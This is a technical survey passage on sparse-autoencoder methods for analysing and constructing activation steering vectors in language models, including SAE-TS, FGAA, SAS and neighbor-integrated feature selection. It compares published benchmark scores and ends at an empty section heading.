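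A close fit also doesn't guarantee that the chosen features matter for steering. This happened with task vectors, which are average activations at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small". Adding one at the arrow of a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (2024) reports that encoding and decoding an English-to-Spanish task vector almost completely destroyed its effect. A task vector involves no subtraction, so missing components can't be the reason. An average over many prompts is apparently unusual enough to cause the problem by itself. Gradient pursuit also worked poorly because it first picked features that are active on most text, sometimes about thirty of them.

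The remedy was to optimize the coefficients for their effect on the model. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, start from the encoder's coefficients θ, decode them into a vector, and add it to 24 prompts that contain no examples. They then adjust θ by gradient descent to minimize

L(θ) = −log p(correct outputs) + λ‖θ‖₁

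The second term is λ times the total size of the coefficients, and it pushes unhelpful coefficients toward zero. On several Gemma models and Phi-3, this removed 50 to 80 percent of the active features while keeping the vector's effect. In the 2024 version, the number of features fell from about 100 to between 8 and 15, and the cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals.

This procedure removes irrelevant features that the encoder's bias has switched on, provided there is a task with known correct outputs. It doesn't recover negative components, because it searches only the features that the encoder found active. The result is a new vector trained to do the same job, which it may do differently, rather than a decomposition of the original vector. The 2024 post rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low.

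Mayne and colleagues suggest a simpler repair: encode the positive and negative examples separately, and subtract afterwards. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative, so both problems go away. In the two-dimensional example, the negative examples encode to 5 of A and 0 of B, the positive examples to 0 of each, and the difference is the correct −5 and 0. The remaining weakness is the reconstruction error. Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction ĥ and an error e, so averaging over each set and subtracting gives

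v = D(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

where the bars mark averages and the decoder's constant has cancelled. Any error common to both sets cancels as well, and what is lost is the part that differs between them. If the SAE represents the behavior badly, that part could be large.

Mayne and colleagues did not test the proposal, but Conmy and Nanda had already tried something close to it on GPT-2-XL. Their vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Passing both prompts through the SAE before subtracting gave a vector that was slightly better than the original at low and high strengths and clearly worse at intermediate strengths. They also built a vector from only the ten most active features of the positive prompt. Subtracting three to five features found only on the negative prompt greatly improved it. This surprised them, but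 it would be expected if about half of a mean-difference vector consists of negative components. The evidence is weak because they tested only one vector and did not think the SAE was very good. Several later methods also subtract in feature space and steer with the result.

### Training a dictionary on differences

Another option is to change the dictionary. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) allowed negative activations. Their SAE keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, so one feature can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman", where an ordinary SAE would need two. They report better reconstruction than ordinary SAEs and steering at least as good as with mean-difference vectors. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found worse reconstruction on both models it tested. Signed features also only address the missing negative components. An encoder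 trained on whole activations will still have a bias that doesn't suit a difference between activations.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by training on differences between the activations of paired texts, with an encoder that allows negative values. The paper scores the learned features by how well they correlate with known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On Gemma-2-2B, with two concepts that tend to occur together, the new method scored 0.90 and the Gemma Scope SAE 0.58. On a refusal dataset, the new method scored 0.62, the SAE 0.61 and a supervised probe 0.90.

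In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the data behind a single steering vector. One of their vectors contrasts answers to medical questions with answers to general instructions, and another contrasts unsafe with safe responses. They match each token activation from the positive set with the most similar one from the negative set and subtract, which should cancel whatever the two tokens have in common. They train an SAE on these differences. It has only 16 features, with about four active at a time, and no bias term in its decoder, so every reconstruction is a weighted sum of learned directions. Feature activations still can't be negative, but this matters less here because a dictionary trained on differences can learn "less of A" as a separate direction.

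Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether the dictionary captures the full steering vector by rescaling the mean-difference vector to the typical length of the training differences and passing it through the SAE. The reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Rescaling is enough here because the training differences also lack the ever-present components. The test is fairly easy, though, since the mean-difference vector is close to an average of the training data, and between 9 and 14 of the 16 features were active.

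The directions also steered more consistently than the full mean-difference vector. A language model described what each direction added to the answers, and language-model judges kept the directions that were relevant, distinct and true to their description. To measure consistency, another judge named the main concept that steering introduced in each of 128 answers, and the score is the average similarity between these concepts. The directions that were kept scored higher than the mean-difference vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. For Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, the medical directions averaged 0.455, compared with 0.176 for the mean-difference vector. Removing an unwanted direction from a mean-difference vector also changed the model's behavior, mainly at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model.

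Only part of the improvement comes from the SAE. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to 16 randomly chosen differences. At least one passed in seven cases, and in five of those the selected differences beat the mean-difference vector. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, scored higher than the SAE in five of eight cases. The SAE has a clearer advantage in the number of usable directions, with 36 in all against 13 for random selection. With 128 features on one model and layer, it produced 33, while the singular vectors gave 11. Nearly every stage also relies on language-model judges, with no human check.

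This approach loses much of the appeal of a general SAE, because each new contrast needs its own dictionary, its own labels for the directions, and more examples than a mean-difference vector requires. Someone who only wants to know what a vector represents may not need a dictionary. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write texts that activate a given direction. Given eight such texts, a judge picked the right concept from ten options for 95.8 percent of the AxBench vectors they tested.

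## Can a steering vector be optimized to activate a chosen feature?

SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS) starts from a chosen feature and looks for a steering vector that makes the model write text in which this feature is active. This reverses decomposition, which starts from a vector and looks for its features. To find such vectors, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered a model with 50,000 vectors, recorded how each one changed the features in the model's text, and fitted a formula that predicts the change for any vector. Someone has to pick the feature, but the method needs no labelled texts about the target.

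### A feature's direction can produce a different feature

Steering with a feature's own decoder direction, the obvious choice, sometimes activates other features instead. Feature 12904 in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B is active on months that follow a day number, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues steered with its decoder direction, the model wrote the digits of years. The month feature was not among the ten features whose activations rose most, which included one for the number two, one for the last digit of a year and one for the third digit of a year such as 2015.

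This makes sense, because a year usually follows "1st of January". The "primary" feature in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which made the model write "school", seems to work the same way.

Chalnev and colleagues call the month feature a cherry-picked example. They also describe a feature for the word "say" whose direction raised a feature for "Hello". The direction for a wedding feature worked much better, raising the feature itself by 2.35 and a feature for wedding invitations by 2.42.

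Features with similar effects don't necessarily have similar decoder directions. In early work on the first-generation Gemma 2B model, Chalnev and colleagues searched for wedding-related features in two ways, by similarity of decoder direction and by similarity of effect. Both searches found features for marriage, husband and wife. The search by decoder direction also found parents and siblings, while the search by effect instead found the ceremony, the venue, the bride and groom, and newlyweds. They picked the features in each group by eye, so the example illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it.

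### Measuring what a vector does to the text

Chalnev and colleagues measure the effect of a steering vector in three steps:

1. Generate many short texts with the vector added, and many without it.
2. Run all the texts back through the model up to the SAE's layer, and encode the activation at every token.
3. Average each feature's activation over all tokens of the steered texts, and subtract its average over the unsteered texts.

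The result is a list y with one entry per feature:

y = z̄(steered text) − z̄(unsteered text)

They generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for each of the 16,384 features in the layer-12 dictionary, or about 470 million tokens in total.

The second pass through the model is essential because the encoder then receives only the activations of the finished text. If one encoded the activations during steering, at the layer where the vector is added, a decoder direction would tend to activate its own feature merely because it had been added. With the second pass, the month direction is credited with years, which is what it produced. The second pass also avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues found when they encoded steering vectors directly.

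Many of the measured effects are uninformative. The month direction had its largest effect, 4.58, on a feature that is active on 45 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning. The feature for the number two had the second-largest increase, at only 1.38. Features as common as the first one probably shift whenever steering disturbs the text, so a method that targets one feature has to deal with the part of the effect that most steering vectors share.

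### From measured effects to a steering vector

The formula that predicts the effects is linear, and Chalnev and colleagues call it an effect approximator:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, written as a row and scaled to length 1. The matrix M has one row per activation dimension and one column per feature, and b has one entry per feature. For training vectors, they used 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE (about 65,000 features) for the same layer. They measured each vector's effect, then adjusted M and b to minimize the squared difference between predicted and measured effects.

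The predicted effect of a vector x on feature j is the inner product of x with column M_j, plus the constant b_j. The unit vector with the largest predicted effect therefore points along M_j. This column is roughly a weighted sum of the tested vectors, with the most weight on those that raised feature j more than usual. The sum doesn't treat the feature's own decoder direction differently from any other direction.

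The constant b is the predicted change that occurs whatever the direction of x. To counteract it, SAE-TS subtracts a second term:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ Mb/‖Mb‖

The vector Mb is the sum of all columns of M, each multiplied by its feature's entry in b. Adding Mb therefore shifts features in the direction that steering shifts them whichever vector is used, and subtracting it counteracts that shift. Chalnev and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments and rescaled s to length 1.

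For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary has a feature for weddings, a feature for marriage and a common feature without a clear meaning. Suppose the fit gives M the rows (4, 4, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and b = (0, 0, 1). Steering along the first dimension then raises weddings and marriage equally, while steering along the second lowers marriage and raises the common feature. Because of b, the common feature also rises by 1 under any steering.

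To target weddings, one computes

- the wedding column (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) at length 1
- Mb = 0 × (4, 0) + 0 × (4, −1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1)
- s = (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which becomes (0.71, −0.71) at length 1

Steering with (1, 0) alone has predicted effects of 4 on weddings, 4 on marriage and 1 on the common feature. With s, the effects are 2.83, 3.54 and 0.29. The second term removes most of the rise in the common feature but also makes the wedding feature rise less. The marriage feature now rises more than the wedding feature, because the formula has no term to limit it.

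### Why not hold every other feature still?

One could also set a target effect of 1 for the chosen feature and 0 for all the others, then solve for the steering vector whose predicted effect comes closest. The pseudoinverse of M gives this vector directly.

In the example, leaving b aside, this means minimizing

(4x₁ − 1)² + (4x₁ − x₂)² + x₂²

The solution is x = (1/6, 1/3), or (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. The scaled vector raises weddings by 1.79 and marriage by 0.89, so it separates the two features better than (1, 0) does. But its effect on weddings is less than half that of (1, 0), because it points mostly along the second dimension, which keeps marriage down but doesn't affect weddings.

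On Gemma-2-2B, the pseudoinverse did much worse than SAE-TS. Over nine topics, its behavior-coherence score, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.120, compared with 0.360 for SAE-TS and 0.129 for plain decoder directions. On the wedding topic, it scored 0.057 and SAE-TS scored 0.543.

Chalnev and colleagues present this as an empirical finding, but the wedding example suggests a reason. Real text about weddings also activates features for marriage, invitations and family, so a vector that raised the wedding feature and left the other 16,383 unchanged would have to make the model produce a kind of text that rarely occurs. Noise probably contributes too, because the pseudoinverse cancels unwanted effects by relying heavily on directions in which the fitted effects are small, and measurement error distorts small effects the most.

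It is more surprising that SAE-TS works despite ignoring the other features. Chalnev and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for side effects already present in the training data. Before measuring a vector, they set its strength so that the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 0.5 above the unsteered level. Some directions reach this limit at a much lower strength than others. In their work on refusal, Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along a decoder direction with many close neighbors also pushes on those neighbors, which would explain why such features need less strength.

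Suppose two directions raise the wedding feature equally, by 0.1 per unit of strength. The first changes little else and reaches the loss limit at strength 40, so its measured effect on weddings is 4. The second disturbs many other features and reaches the limit at strength 20, so its measured effect is 2. Both enter the fit as vectors of length 1, so the second appears half as effective as the first, and M_j points more toward the first. Later steps don't need information about which other features the second direction disturbed.

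The penalty depends on the loss, though, not on the number of unwanted features, so a vector that adds an unrelated theme is barely penalized if it doesn't make the model much worse at prediction.

### The test on nine topics

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They generated 256 texts for each setting by having the model continue "I think" for 32 tokens, with the steering vector added at every token. They had gpt-4o-mini rate each text from 1 to 10 for the topic and for coherence. They then averaged each kind of rating, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and multiplied them to get the behavior-coherence score.

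The table shows each method's best score across steering strengths. The mean-difference vector comes from positive and negative prompts for each topic, and the single-feature method steers with the decoder direction of the feature that SAE-TS targets.

| Topic | 2B: SAE-TS | 2B: mean difference | 2B: single feature | 9B: SAE-TS | 9B: mean difference | 9B: single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
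| Anger | 0.242 | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.231 | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Christian | 0.330 | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.155 |
| Conspiracy | 0.373 | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.434 | 0.300 |
| French | 0.319 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.420 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| London | 0.538 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.314 | 0.066 | 0.112 |
| Love | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.337 | 0.116 |
| Praise | 0.284 | 0.133 | 0.265 | 0.519 | 0.197 | 0.374 |
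| Want to die | 0.187 | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.127 | 0.152 | 0.165 |
| Wedding | 0.543 | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.549 | 0.222 | 0.285 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.338 | 0.253 | 0.218 |

The improvement over steering with the single feature's decoder direction is large on both models. Both methods target the same feature, so this is good evidence that poor steering can come from the decoder direction rather than the choice of feature.

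The comparison with the mean-difference vector is less clear. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference beats SAE-TS on four topics and nearly ties with it on anger. SAE-TS has the higher average largely because of London and weddings, which account for two thirds of its total advantage on the smaller model and three quarters on the larger one. At strength 100 on the smaller model, the published SAE-TS samples for London mention the National Portrait Gallery and a family home in north London. The mean-difference samples go off topic to hotels and sports clubs, and the single-feature samples are broken English that never mentions the city. It isn't clear why the mean-difference vector fails so badly here when it works reasonably well for love or conspiracies.

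The mean-difference scores for the 2B model come from an appendix. The scores in the paper's main results are lower, averaging 0.123. Chalnev and colleagues thank a GitHub user for finding a bug in their mean-difference code, and the lower scores seem to predate the fix.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, reran the comparison with 100 texts per vector. On the 2B model, the averages were 0.365 for SAE-TS, 0.220 for the mean difference and 0.140 for the single feature. On the 9B model, they were 0.347, 0.273 and 0.227, and the mean difference beat SAE-TS on five topics, though by only 0.005 on anger. These results closely match the appendix numbers, which supports them. But Soo and colleagues used Chalnev and colleagues' released effect approximators, so they replicated the test and not the whole method.

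### How far the scores can be trusted

The behavior-coherence score combines average scores instead of the scores for each text, a weakness it shares with Arad and colleagues' version of the AxBench score. Even the unsteered texts scored only 0.64 for coherence, so the top of the scale can't be reached in practice, and 0.538 on London is better than it looks.

Taking the peak over all strengths inflates every method's score, since some of the peak is luck. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues confirmed the chosen strengths on new texts, but Chalnev and colleagues did not. They repeated the test with the opening "Surprisingly," and found similar results on the 2B model. The task is still very open-ended, because the model has no question to answer, so the test has no equivalent of AxBench's relevance rating. AxBench did not include SAE-TS, and the nine-topic test has no prompting baseline, so how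 far SAE-TS still trails prompting is unknown.

The steering strengths are also high, with the best strength for London at 100. Soo and colleagues measured how steering affects the 2B model on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. With all the steering methods, scores stayed near normal below a strength of 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150. A model steered at a strength of 100 can therefore write a fluent sentence about a gallery and still have lost much of its ability to answer questions.

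Chalnev and colleagues raise a doubt about the coherence ratings. As steering strength increases, coherence with SAE-TS rises from 0.64 to about 0.71 and then falls, a pattern they saw with no other method they tested. They traced the rise to the second term of the formula by steering with −Mb alone, which raised coherence to 0.72 at strength 60. Random vectors did not raise it.

They offer two explanations. The first is that some features may be active mainly on incoherent text and become more active whenever steering damages the model, in which case subtracting Mb would suppress them and improve the text. The second is that steering with −Mb fills the text with proper nouns, and gpt-4o-mini may rate a sentence about the Black Keys' new video as more coherent than a vague one. At strength 100, nearly every text had a proper noun. One of the four published samples mentions London, so the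 term might also help with that topic directly.

A rise from 0.64 to 0.71 increases the behavior-coherence score by about 11 percent. On the 2B model, SAE-TS scores 66 percent higher than the mean difference, so an artifact of this size can't explain most of the lead. However, the term could matter more at higher strengths, and there are no results without it because λ was 1 in every experiment.

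Choosing the feature also takes some judgment. Chalnev and colleagues picked the features by hand. The 9B dictionary had no feature specific to London, so they used a mix of three features, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. SAE-TS still scored 0.314 on London, well above the other two methods.

### Rotating decoder directions

A user could also want to target a feature that has no usable column M_j, because it appears only in a larger dictionary or hardly ever came up in the measured texts. For these cases, Chalnev and colleagues devised rotation steering, which learns the general relation between decoder directions and targeted vectors and applies it to the new feature.

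They first combine all the pairs of targeted vectors M_j and decoder directions d_j into one square matrix, and factor it with a singular value decomposition:

C = Σ M_j d_jᵀ = UΣ′Vᵀ

The sum in the middle expression runs over all features in the dictionary, and Σ′ on the right holds the singular values. Dropping them leaves R = UVᵀ, which can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it. Among all such transformations, R brings the decoder directions, taken together, closest to their targeted vectors. The steering vector for a new feature with decoder direction d is Rd, scaled to length 1, minus the same Mb term. The feature can come from any SAE trained on the same layer.

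Rotation steering averaged 0.312 on the 2B model, compared with 0.129 for unrotated decoder directions and 0.360 for SAE-TS. It beat SAE-TS on anger, conspiracies, French and wanting to die, but did much worse on London and nearly failed on Christianity, scoring 0.087. Applying the same rotation to every feature, together with the Mb term, recovered about four fifths of what SAE-TS gains over plain feature steering. Much of the mismatch between a feature's decoder direction and the vector that produces the feature therefore seems to be systematic rather than specific to each feature. The nine features all came from the dictionary used to compute R, so the test doesn't cover the new features that the method is meant for. But each is only one of 16,384 features in the sum, so it can't have influenced R very much.

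### Reusing or avoiding the measurements

The main practical obstacle is collecting the training data. Soo and colleagues note that this takes a long time and that every layer needs its own set. At the time of their paper, the only public approximators were for layer 12 of the two base Gemma models. Soo and colleagues used these for their method, FGAA, which targets a whole set of features chosen with labelled examples.

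Two papers from 2026 try to predict the effects of steering without generating any text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) looks for features whose decoder directions already steer cleanly. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how consistently steering changed the model's predictions and how many later-layer features it disturbed. Duan then tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering, such as how crowded the feature's neighborhood is and which tokens its direction promotes.

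In GPT-2-small, features that Duan predicted to be clean steered more consistently on new texts and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, they disturbed fewer other features but did not steer more consistently. The predictions were weakest for Gemma-2-2B, the model on which SAE-TS did best, and the most useful statistic varied by model. Duan added each direction at a single token with a strength of 1, so the results may not apply to the much stronger steering in the nine-topic test.

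Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, replaces the measured matrix with one computed from the SAE's own weights. If feature i is active on a share p_i of the tokens in some set of texts, Morise assumes that adding a small vector v changes this share in proportion to

p_i (1 − p_i) (Ev)_i

where E is the encoder matrix. The first two factors make the change largest for features that are active about half the time. The third is the encoder's response to the vector itself. Morise then solves for the vector that brings these shares closest to those in a set of target texts.

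This takes far less computation than generating text for 50,000 vectors, but it assumes that the features the encoder finds in a vector are the ones that will appear in the text. For the month direction, this method would presumably predict more months, not more years. The assumption may do less harm when the target is a whole pattern of features instead of one. Morise made an instruction-tuned Llama model ask particular kinds of questions, for example about causes or alternatives. On six of the seven kinds, the vectors worked better than those of an earlier method that also uses labelled texts and an SAE. Morise did not compare them with SAE-TS, so it is unclear how much measuring features in generated text would improve the results.

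## Can labelled examples choose a whole set of features to steer with?

SAE-TS targets one feature, which someone has to find by hand. A dictionary doesn't always have a single good feature for a concept, as Chalnev and colleagues found with London. Labelled examples can be used to select several features at once and to set a weight for each.

### Subtracting in feature space

The simplest version runs the SAE's encoder on every positive and negative example, averages each feature's activation over each set, and subtracts:

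Δ_i = z̄_i(positive) − z̄_i(negative)

It then keeps the k features with the largest differences and adds up their decoder directions, each weighted by its difference:

v = Σ Δ_i d_i

This is the fix that Mayne and colleagues proposed, except that it keeps only the top features. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the two main ways to find features for steering are to contrast two sets of examples and to read automatic descriptions of the features.

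Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compare texts that show a behavior with neutral texts, give the top k features equal weight, and reverse the vector's sign to suppress the behavior. For refusal, the top-ranked features seem to depend little on the selection method. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that taking the difference between the average encodings of harmful and harmless texts gave the same top two features as two sparse-approximation algorithms.

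Ranking by raw difference can favour common features over those specific to the topic. Suppose a common feature averages 40 on the positive examples and 37 on the negative ones, while a wedding feature averages 2 and 0. The common feature ranks higher because its difference is 3 and the wedding feature's is 2.

*Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2025) filters the features with a method called sparse activation steering (SAS). *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies SAS to a music-generating model, describes the steps. A feature counts as present in a set if it is active at least 8 percent of the time. SAS discards features present in both sets, then subtracts what remains of the negative set from what remains of the positive set. Discarding shared features removes the common feature in the example, but it would also remove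 a wedding feature that was active on 60 percent of the positive examples and 10 percent of the negative ones, even though that might be the best feature available.

Bayat and colleagues tested SAS on Gemma 2 models. In the first version of *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, posted in February 2025, they described the result as finer-grained control. In the later conference version, they say that SAS steers about as well as ordinary activation vectors and that its advantage is interpretability, because features are easier to combine. They also found that SAS vectors tended to become sparser as the dictionary grew.

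### Feature Guided Activation Additions

Even in a well-chosen set, a feature's decoder direction may produce some other feature in the text. Soo and colleagues therefore use the labels only to decide which features the text should contain. They leave the construction of the vector to Chalnev and colleagues' effect approximator, ŷ = xM + b. Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) has five steps:

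1. Encode the examples, average each feature over all tokens and examples in each set, and subtract.
2. Set the difference to zero for every feature with an activation density above 1 percent, meaning that it is active on more than one token in a hundred.
3. Do the same for features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of every text. Soo and colleagues found that these often caused artifacts in the output.
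4. Keep the n₁ largest positive differences and the n₂ largest negative ones, and scale them so that their absolute values add up to 1. The result is a target t with one entry per feature.
5. Compute the steering vector

s = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

If t has a single nonzero entry, s is the SAE-TS vector for that feature. If t has several nonzero entries, Mt is a weighted sum of the corresponding columns of M. SAS keeps features that are common in examples of the behavior, while FGAA removes features that are common in general.

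Among the published features for praise on Gemma-2-2B, the four largest differences left after filtering are 3.130 for "sentence starters and transitional phrases", 2.062 for positive feedback, 1.545 for admiring adjectives and 1.373 for positive evaluations. With n₁ = 4, the entries of t would be 0.39, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.17. The largest weight would therefore go to the feature least related to praise, though its label is automatic and may be wrong.

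In the set for love, the fourth-largest difference belongs to an unwanted feature, described as "coordinating conjunctions connecting clauses", which is easy to trace to the examples. Soo and colleagues used ten short positive examples and ten negative ones. Five of the positive examples contain the word "and", as in "your kindness and compassion", and none of the negative ones do. The SAE makes such accidental differences visible but doesn't remove them. A user could do that by deleting the conjunction feature or rewriting the examples.

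### Negative features

Soo and colleagues eventually set n₂ to zero, because negative features often made steering worse. They point out that the positive features for praise form a coherent group, while the negative ones range from crime to sarcasm to possessive pronouns. Suppressing so many kinds of text may also suppress things the model needs to write normally.

The negative features also depend heavily on the examples. For conspiracies, one of them represents descriptions of the weather, and steering away from it does nothing to produce conspiracy theories. It was presumably selected because one of the ten negative examples is "The weather forecast says it might rain tomorrow".

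SAS keeps its negative features, and Conmy and Nanda greatly improved a wedding vector by subtracting a few negative features. The examples may explain the difference. Conmy and Nanda's two prompts were nearly identical, and SAS also uses contrasting pairs of prompts. When the examples match closely, a feature found only on the negative side probably relates to the behavior, but when they are unrelated sentences, it may represent anything. Suppressing a concept may not require a separate set of negative features. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) found that, in models that generate audio, reversing the positive vector suppressed a concept better than building a vector from features of the opposite prompts.

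### FGAA on nine topics

These are the behavior-coherence scores from Soo and colleagues' rerun of the nine-topic test, now with FGAA included:

| Topic | 2B: FGAA | 2B: SAE-TS | 2B: mean difference | 9B: FGAA | 9B: SAE-TS | 9B: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.322 | 0.264 | 0.155 | 0.212 | 0.236 | 0.241 |
| Christian | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.306 | 0.380 |
| Conspiracy | 0.373 | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.413 | 0.320 | 0.420 |
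| French | 0.391 | 0.304 | 0.274 | 0.441 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| London | 0.519 | 0.557 | 0.033 | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.052 |
| Love | 0.580 | 0.432 | 0.326 | 0.544 | 0.288 | 0.380 |
| Praise | 0.591 | 0.268 | 0.170 | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.252 |
| Want to die | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.145 |
| Wedding | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.189 | 0.560 | 0.571 | 0.265 |
| Average | 0.470 | 0.365 | 0.220 | 0.398 | 0.347 | 0.273 |

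On the smaller model, FGAA scores best on every topic except London. On the larger model, it scores best on only four of the nine topics, and the topic of love accounts for more than half of its total lead over SAE-TS.

Judging by average scores, roughly 70 percent of the improvement on both models came from the effect approximator and 30 percent from targeting a set of features instead of one. On the 2B model, steering with one feature's decoder direction scored 0.140, using the effect approximator to target that feature scored 0.365, and using it to target a set of features scored 0.470. On the 9B model, the corresponding scores were 0.227, 0.347 and 0.398. Soo and colleagues did not test the same sets without the approximator, so it is unclear whether a set of plain decoder directions would have gained as much.

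FGAA also had an advantage in tuning. For every topic, Soo and colleagues tried n₁ from 1 to 8, with 30 texts for each value, and used the best value. SAE-TS used a single feature chosen in advance. Some of FGAA's lead therefore comes from trying eight values, which matters more on the 9B model, where the lead is only 0.051.

### Why is the lead smaller on the larger model?

Soo and colleagues suggest that FGAA's effectiveness may scale non-linearly with model size, but this only describes the result. Their set-up points to two more specific possible explanations. First, they steered both models at layer 12, which is almost halfway through Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers but less than a third of the way through Gemma-2-9B's 42. Arad and colleagues found that features in early layers tend to have little effect on the output. Second, both dictionaries have 16,384 features, although the larger model's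 activations have 3,584 dimensions instead of 2,304. The larger model's concepts probably have to share features more often, as the missing London feature suggests.

Neither explanation quite fits the results of the other methods. The mean difference and the single decoder direction both did better on the 9B model than on the 2B model. Only FGAA and SAE-TS, which use the effect approximator, did worse. This suggests that the approximator is part of the problem. It has over 50% more coefficients to fit for the larger model and may predict the effects less accurately. But FGAA's average fell by 0.072 and SAE-TS's by only 0.018, so the choice of features probably matters too. Repeating the 9B test at a later layer with a larger dictionary would help to separate these causes, but it would require training a new approximator.

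### Are the highest-scoring features the right ones?

FGAA uses at most eight features, but other methods use a hundred or more, so for them it matters a great deal how far down the ranking the features are still useful. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Yutian Liu, Xu Wang and Difan Zou examine four ways of ranking features. One uses the difference in mean activation, another uses the difference in how often the feature is active, and a third combines the two. The fourth, SpARE, uses mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about the model's behavior.

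They varied k from 100 to 1,500 on three tasks. Success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so the later features added little or did harm. They also built 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few of 32 noisy results would beat the original by luck alone.

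Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. If some of these rarely fire in the labelled examples, they rank low even though they would help. The proposed remedy, neighbor-integrated selection, works as follows:

1. Rank the features by any of the four scores, and form a pool that is larger than the k features needed.
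2. Take the highest-ranked feature as a core feature, and add the β features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it.
3. Continue with the next feature in the ranking until there are k features in all.
4. Multiply each neighbor's weight by its highest cosine similarity to a core feature.

With k = 100 and β = 4, there would be 20 core features and 80 neighbors if no neighborhoods overlapped. A neighbor with a similarity of 0.2 would keep a fifth of its weight.

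The table shows success rates in percent for two of the rankings and, for comparison, the ordinary mean-difference vector. In the first task, a passage conflicts with what the model has learned. The other tasks are to change the sentiment of a text and to make a text less toxic.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: conflict | Llama-2-7B: sentiment | Llama-2-7B: toxicity | Gemma-2-2B: conflict | Gemma-2-2B: sentiment | Gemma-2-2B: toxicity |
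|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference of activations | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Mean difference of features, top k | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| The same with neighbors | 68.6 | 62.7 | 85.3 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |
| Mutual information, top k | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |
| The same with neighbors | 71.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 75.5 |

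The simple feature-space method beats the ordinary mean-difference vector in five of the six columns, a better result than the "on par" that Bayat and colleagues reported. On Llama's sentiment task, it also lowered the fluency score from 4.37 to 3.98, so some of the improvement there may come from stronger steering. On Gemma's conflict task, the ordinary vector beats every feature-based method, with or without neighbors.

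Adding neighbors improved all 24 combinations of ranking, model and task, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Seventeen of the improvements passed a lenient significance test (p < 0.1, with five random seeds). On the newer Gemma3-12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, usually by about a point. The choice of ranking sometimes matters much more than adding neighbors. On Llama's sentiment task, the four rankings scored between 45.1 and 65.6 before Liu and colleagues added any neighbors.

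The best evidence that similarity matters comes from Gemma's toxicity task. Replacing the neighbors with random features from the pool lowered success by 2 to 6 points, to below the plain top-k result for all four rankings.

It is less clear whether the neighbors are fragments of split concepts. Liu and colleagues list neighbors for five core features from the toxicity task. A core feature for strong frustration has a plausible neighbor, profanity, but their cosine similarity is only 0.20. The most similar pair, at 0.54, is a feature for differing perspectives in relationships and one for women's health at work. Going by these labels, the reweighting step favors some irrelevant neighbors over relevant ones. Removing that step made little difference in the published ablation.

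### Matching the firing rates of a target text

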